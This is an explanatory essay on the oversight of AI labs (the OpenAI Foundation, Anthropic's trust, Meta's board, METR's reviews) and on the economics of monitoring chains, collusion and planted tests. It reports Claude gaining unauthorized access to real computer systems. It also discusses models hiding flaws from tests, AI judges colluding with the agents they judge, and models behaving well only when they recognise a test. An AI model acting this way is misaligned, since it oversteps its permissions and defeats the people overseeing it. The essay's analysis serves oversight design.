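OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than its old structure could attract. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

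The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it oversees safety practices and can halt model releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the company's board but isn't a member. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

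This gives the committee a clearer power than the directors of 2023 had, since it can stop one release without dismissing anyone. But at the time of the restructuring, all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If they wanted to replace the committee's members, the main obstacles would be their promises to the two attorneys general and the publicity. Most of the Foundation's wealth was in OpenAI shares, so a halted release could cost the Foundation money too. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for information about the models.

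Power over releases may come too late if a model does harm before its release. California sued the Foundation on November 16, 2026 (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and made misleading statements about safety. The case followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the committee would have had to intervene during testing, when it had less reason to review the model because the product was unfinished.

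### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a trust the power to choose most of its directors. The Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the Trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. It argues that directors who answer only to stockholders would have too little incentive to protect the public when the interests of stockholders and the public conflict.

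The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising goals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It also receives advance notice of some major decisions.

An overseer entitled to appoint most of a board may not hold a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four of seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since May. If the Trust's three directors had voted one way and the other three the other, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie. By not filling the seat, the Trust had given up its majority for several months. Nobody had blocked an appointment, as the United States did at the WTO, and nothing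 suggests that the directors ever split this way.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed beforehand, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
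| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Nobody can therefore buy control of Anthropic on the open market, the way the Golden Boys bought votes at Compound. Even someone who bought every Class A share would lose a general vote to the founders. To corrupt the Trust, someone would have to win over some of its five trustees, who have no shares to sell.

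Money can still bring influence without votes. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the time of the offering and had agreed to provide up to another $10 billion on certain conditions. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock while also supplying equipment and offering to finance the purchase of that equipment. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its money and job offers mattered a great deal. Anthropic has more suppliers and kept about $117 billion from the share sales, so any one supplier should have less leverage.

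Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and has described this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops writes that the trust agreement was still secret as late as October 2026. Turning the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent, so any way of overriding the Trust was probably in that agreement.

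Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, but Anthropic's founders and employees would apparently have a formal way to reverse the Trust's. This power might rescue the company from bad trustees, but it also means the Trust can't count on winning a conflict with the people it is most likely to need to restrain.

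In a filing quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic defends the founders' votes by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founders who care about safety could resist investors who want faster growth. But the argument depends on the founders staying right about what the mission requires, and the independent trustees were there because the founders might be wrong.

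The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She therefore helps choose candidates for the board that supervises her, although the Trust still decides who fills most of the seats.

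Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special stock will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Staggered terms protect a board from a sudden takeover, but they can also make a captured board slower to replace, as long terms did at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal.

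### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further than either AI company in letting outsiders overrule it, but on much narrower questions. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, decides whether individual posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg justified the board by saying that the company should not make so many important decisions about free expression on its own. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

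Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, and then chose the other founding members with them. It pays for the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back, and the trustees can't remove members for their rulings. This protects members better than an annual budget would. But Meta can decline to put in more money, so members who want the board to survive have some reason not to antagonize the company.

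Meta's Oversight Board has overturned the company's original decision in most of its published cases. This is some evidence of independence, but those rulings do little harm to Meta's business. A company can easily agree to restore a post even if it would never accept an outside veto over a major product. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, which affected far more posts than the board could review. The board criticized how Meta had made the changes but had no power to reverse them.

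Meta also controls much of the evidence. When the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Unlike the arbitrators in the P&ID case, the board at least knew that some of its questions had gone unanswered. It later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a program that gave prominent users extra review before their posts came down. The board learned how far the program reached only after a newspaper exposed it.

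### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can only read Anthropic's evidence and publish an opinion; it cannot overrule the company. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed how likely the company's models were to cause a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

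The report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons, including experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests, but says each makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Moderate reasons like these can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but two of them would fail together if a model could hide the same flaw from both the tests and the people using it. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude, like other AI judges, may share blind spots with the model it is judging.

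In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable of catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is much weaker reassurance than it first seems, because the models' limits will stop protecting against that harm as the models improve.

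Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other internal evidence, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

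Anthropic had already begun to give METR better access by the time this review came out, but these reviewers did not have it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced near-employee access for six METR staff and said it would have no right to veto the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

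That is a legitimate reason, since helping competitors speed up could increase the risk. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

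Even a small difference between the public and private versions of a report can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what each version of the August report said about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The public version described the speedup as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

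Anthropic decides whether to invite METR back, so METR has a reason to be gentle. METR reduces this pressure by not taking Anthropic's money. For the November assessment it accepted only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's record is also encouraging. An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic agreed to revise the report and then gave METR more access.

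Preparing for an outside reviewer can also uncover problems that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering evidence METR had requested. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

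## Whether another layer of oversight helps

METR checks Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, but METR could also be wrong or come under pressure, and so could anyone who checked METR. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that if every guard needs another guard, the chain requires an infinite number of guards, which no society has.

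Hurwicz suggests several ways to end it:

- Some powerful people are honest for ethical reasons, and well-run societies try to make them judges.
- Voters can act as the top guards, because they can remove officials who tolerate corruption.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last.
- Ambitious officials may expose corruption to further their careers. In Hurwicz's example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests.

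None of these is dependable. Voters can act only if they notice the corruption. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) points out that a circle of guards is vulnerable to collusion because each guard has some power over her own guard. The officials who ran the sting presumably gained more from it than they would have from a share of the bribes. A designer who can't count on officials having that incentive has to make honesty profitable, and economists have tried to calculate how much that would cost.

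### The price of a supervisor's honesty

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence against the agent. She can hide evidence but can't fabricate it, and the agent can pay her to stay silent.

In the coding example, the client is the principal, the developer is the agent, and a single engineer can play the supervisor. If she reports a flaw, the developer loses its $1,000 fee, so it will pay up to $1,000 for her silence. Let L be what the developer would lose from a report, and t what each dollar of a bribe is worth to her, which may be less than a dollar because she has to hide the money. Silence stops paying once her reward for a report reaches

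R = tL.

The client has to offer $1,000 if she can keep the whole bribe, and $700 if hiding it costs her 30 cents of every dollar.

If 10 of every 100 pieces of code are bad and she finds the flaw in eight of them, the full reward costs the client $8,000. The client saves the same amount in fees by rejecting those eight pieces, so its only gain is avoiding the harm they would have done.

Much of this money goes to people who would have reported the flaw anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) studies a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both for refusing bribes. If one engineer in ten is dishonest, the client spends $8,000 to prevent an average of 0.8 bribes, or $10,000 per bribe prevented. The client would do better to tolerate some bribery unless a hidden flaw costs it more than $10,000.

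Harsher punishment for bad code can make bribery harder to prevent. In an earlier model, from *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. If the developer also owed a $4,000 fine for every flaw the engineer reported, it would pay up to $5,000 for her silence, and her reward would have to rise to match. A fine for bribery itself doesn't have this drawback.

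The developer could also pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to such deals. It finds that the principal can ignore them if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost, presumably because the reward for a report already gives the supervisor enough reason to look.

### Why rewards grow along a chain

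If the engineer can invent flaws, a reward for finding them gives her a reason to do so. Someone then has to check her accusations, someone else has to check that person's, and so on. Strulovici models a chain like this in which nobody has ethical motives. Two conditions have to hold at every level:

- To prevent bribery, a monitor's reward for exposing the person below must be at least as large as that person's punishment. Otherwise both can gain by hiding the evidence.
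- To prevent false accusations, a monitor's expected punishment for making one must be at least as large as her reward.

Investigations sometimes fail, so the punishment has to be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward then has to match that punishment, so both amounts grow with each added monitor. If an investigation exposes a false accusation 80 percent of the time, a $1,000 reward for the first monitor requires a $1,250 punishment, so the second monitor's reward is also $1,250. The tenth monitor's reward is about $7,500, and the thirtieth's is about $646,000.

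Few cases would get that far, but everyone has to believe the money would be there if one did. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, honest investigation breaks down along the whole chain. The proof doesn't apply if one of the monitors is honest for reasons other than the rewards, because the chain can then end with her. An extra layer is therefore most useful when it takes the case to someone more honest, or harder to bribe, than the person below.

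### Outside auditors

Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best arrangement can be to send the external auditor only occasionally, at random.

Suppose an outside auditor charges $500 for each piece of code and always discovers a hidden flaw. The developer then loses its $1,000, and it and the bribed engineer pay fines of $4,000 between them. If the client audits a share p of the code, bribery doesn't pay when

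(1 − p) × $1,000 ≤ p × $4,000,

or when p is at least 20 percent. The audits cost an average of $100 per piece, a fifth of what it would cost to audit everything. Fines of $9,000 would halve the cost again.

But the model avoids the regress only by assuming that the external auditor can't collude. A real auditor may want more work from the developer she audits, and a developer that knows in advance who the auditor will be can offer her a bribe too. Choosing her at random from a large pool at the last minute would make this harder.

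### Testing the monitor with planted violations

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, published in a journal in 2012), the economist David Rahman proposed a way to check a monitor without hiring another one. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Only Bob knows whether he does it, so Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

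Suppose Bob values the effort of checking the till at $10, and Ann tests him by taking money from it one night in ten. She pays him $100 for a correct report on those nights and $11.11 on the others. If Bob checks, he earns $20 a night on average, or $10 after subtracting his effort. He also earns $10 if he always reports a mismatch without checking, or never reports one. Slightly higher payments therefore make checking his best choice. Rarer tests require larger payments, so if Ann took money one night in 100, she would have to pay him $1,000 for catching it.

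Rahman points out that such tests are common. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand them in.

Planted tests are better at catching laziness than bribery. Bob reports a mismatch because he can't tell Ann's test from a theft, but he could if the thief told him which nights to ignore. Similarly, a bribed engineer who knew which code came from the developer could approve that code and still pass every test. Rahman acknowledges that the contract doesn't prevent collusion.

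The tester also has to know the right answer. Ann knows how much she took, but nobody could have planted a test of whether Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit. Final arbiters get the cases that lower judges couldn't settle, so tests are probably hardest to write for the cases that matter most.

Someone still has to check the tester, since Ann could avoid paying Bob by lying about what she took. Rahman shows that with two workers and a monitor, the payments can pass among the three and always add up to zero. The tester then saves no money by lying, so no one else has to check her as long as she has no other stake in the result.

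### Making bribes harder to negotiate

A bribe requires two people to agree on a price, and secrecy can prevent that agreement. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017; journal version 2018) proposes varying monitors' pay at random and keeping each monitor's pay secret from the people she inspects.

Suppose bad code is worth $1,000 to the developer, but the developer loses $2,000 if an engineer reports it. An engineer who hides a flaw has a one in four chance of losing her bonus. If every engineer gets a $4,000 bonus, hiding a flaw costs an engineer $1,000 on average, so to bribe her the developer would have to pay everything it gained from the bad code.

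Now the client gives the $4,000 bonus to a random half of the engineers and nothing to the rest. The developer can still bribe any engineer with $1,000, but that leaves it no profit. A tiny bribe works only on engineers without a bonus, so the developer has an even chance of losing $2,000, which also cancels its gain. The average bonus has fallen to $2,000.

Spreading bonuses over the whole range from zero to $4,000 is cheaper still. If g is the gain from bad code, k the cost of a report and q the chance of catching an engineer who hides a flaw, the lowest average bonus that deters the developer is

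(g/q) × [1 − ((k − g)/g) × ln(k/(k − g))],

or about $1,227 here, a saving of 69 percent.

The scheme fails if engineers can prove what they earn, because those without a bonus could then show the developer their payslips and accept a small bribe. It can also backfire if engineers already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes and the developer can't tell which ones are more reluctant. If strongly reluctant engineers are much more common than weakly reluctant ones, cutting some engineers' pay and raising others' can make more engineers bribable than it protects.

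Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, let both sides have secrets. In their example, a hotel is worth £10 million to a developer, and an auditor has evidence that would stop it. Paying her £10.1 million for the evidence would prevent a bribe. Their cheaper scheme works like poker:

1. The regulator secretly gives the auditor and the developer a random number each, between 0 and 1.
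2. If the auditor reports the evidence, the regulator compares the numbers.
3. If one number is at least twice the other, its holder wins £10.1 million. Otherwise nobody wins.

If the two hid the evidence and split the profit equally, each would get £5 million. But someone with a number close to 1 has about an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth about £5.05 million, so they refuse the deal. People with slightly lower numbers then know that anyone still willing to deal has a number no higher than about theirs. Their chance of winning against such a person is also about even, so they refuse too. The same reasoning applies down to the lowest numbers, so nobody accepts a bribe. On average the regulator pays £5.05 million, half the cost of the simple reward.

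A criminal go-between who learned both numbers could defeat this version, but making the winning margin random solves that at no extra cost. The cost also falls as more people have to agree to the cover-up, and would be about £1 million with ten players. This is a good argument for adding overseers who can each expose a violation, which is different from adding a judge who can overrule the others. The regulator still has to deal the numbers honestly, and the players must be unable to prove theirs to each other.

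### When appeals correct errors

Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) explains why adding a level of appeal can be cheaper than improving every lower judge. The parties often know when a ruling is wrong. If hopeless appeals cost more than they are worth, the parties will mostly appeal rulings that need correcting.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, and an appeal judge reverses 90 percent of wrong rulings and 5 percent of correct ones. An appeal costs $200, and winning it is worth $1,000. The losing party appeals a wrong ruling because the expected return of $900 exceeds the cost, but doesn't appeal a correct one, where the expected return is $50. The appeal judge therefore hears 100 cases instead of 1,000 and corrects 90 errors.

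This depends on the appeal judge being much more likely to reverse a wrong ruling than a correct one. Let c be the chance that the developer has captured the judge, who then always rules in its favor. A developer that lost correctly can now expect

$1,000c + $50(1 − c)

from an appeal. Once c passes about 16 percent, this exceeds the $200 cost, and the developer starts appealing correct rejections. If everyone knows that the judge is captured, the filter works backwards, because only the developer still has a reason to appeal.

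### A second panel or a stronger first one

The client in the coding example might be able to afford either a second panel of engineers or better protection for the existing one, such as higher pay and random audits. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of capturing any ordinary panel, and the protection would cut the chance to 4 percent.

If the second panel can overturn the first in either direction, it becomes the final arbiter. The developer then needs to capture only the new panel, and its chance is still 10 percent. The second panel helps if code needs approval from both, because the developer then has to capture both. If p is the chance of capturing each panel and r the correlation between the two events, the chance of capturing both is

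p² + r × p(1 − p).

| How the client spends the money | Chance of capture if failures are independent | If their correlation is 0.5 | If the panels always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel that can overturn the first | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second panel, with both needed for approval | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Better protection for the first panel | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Requiring both approvals works best if the panels fail independently, but protecting the first panel works better once the correlation between their failures passes one third. The three AI judges in Kota's test made errors that were more correlated than that. If two AI panels' failures were as correlated as those errors, the developer would game both about 6 or 7 percent of the time. Human panels can also fail together if the same company pays them or they read the same false test results.

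The comparison also depends on how much the protection reduces the chance of capture, which a designer would have to estimate. If it cut that chance only to 8 percent, the second panel would be better at any correlation below 0.78.

Requiring a second approval also makes good code easier to block. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of capturing each panel, it can block the developer's code 5 percent of the time when one panel must approve it and almost 10 percent of the time when two independent panels must. A DAO's veto council creates the same risk.

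### Which human measures work on AI judges

Most of these remedies work by changing what a monitor stands to gain or lose, which an AI judge may not care about. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts human measures against collusion into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. It mainly covers agents that collude with one another, but the measures could also apply to an agent that colludes with its judge.

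| Human measure | Proposed version for AI | What the human measure relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, bans and prison | Lower scores in training, loss of tools, exclusion | Fear of losing money, reputation or liberty |
| Leniency and rewards for informers | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties | The same fear, or a wish for money, and knowing that one has colluded |
| Monitoring and audits | Complete logs, overseer agents, random audits | Nothing for detection, but fear of punishment for deterrence |
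| Market design | Sealed decisions, limited communication, a mix of models | Partly a wish to profit by breaking ranks |
| Governance | Separate oversight teams, rotation, gradual release, shutdown | Mostly limits on what people can do, though signed declarations rely on fear of prosecution |

Fines and leniency are the hardest measures to transfer to AI judges. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, but an AI judge faces no such fine. Penalties can work during training. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which a large enough penalty nearly eliminated collusion among pricing algorithms. But these penalties work by changing the program as it learns, so the threat of one may have no effect on a model that has finished training. A developer could also escape a ban by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name.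 Leniency also can't expose a blind spot that judges share, because they can't report an error they don't detect.

Logs, random audits and limits on communication are more promising because they don't rely on incentives for the judge. Planted tests also carry over well from human to AI judges, since a client can replace a model that fails, but a model that recognizes the tests may behave well only while taking them. Rotating human inspectors can break up corrupt friendships, but rotation may achieve less with models because a successor may have the same blind spots.

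Idowu and colleagues describe their work as mainly conceptual, and they didn't test the full set of proposals. They also face the regress problem. If AI systems do the monitoring, the agents they watch might corrupt them, so the monitors would need oversight too.

Like fines, secret bonuses and rewards for reporting would not motivate a model, because it has no use for the money. But the people who train an AI judge, choose which version to use and supply its evidence do care about money and reputation, so a client could still use these incentives, along with outside audits, to make them harder to bribe.
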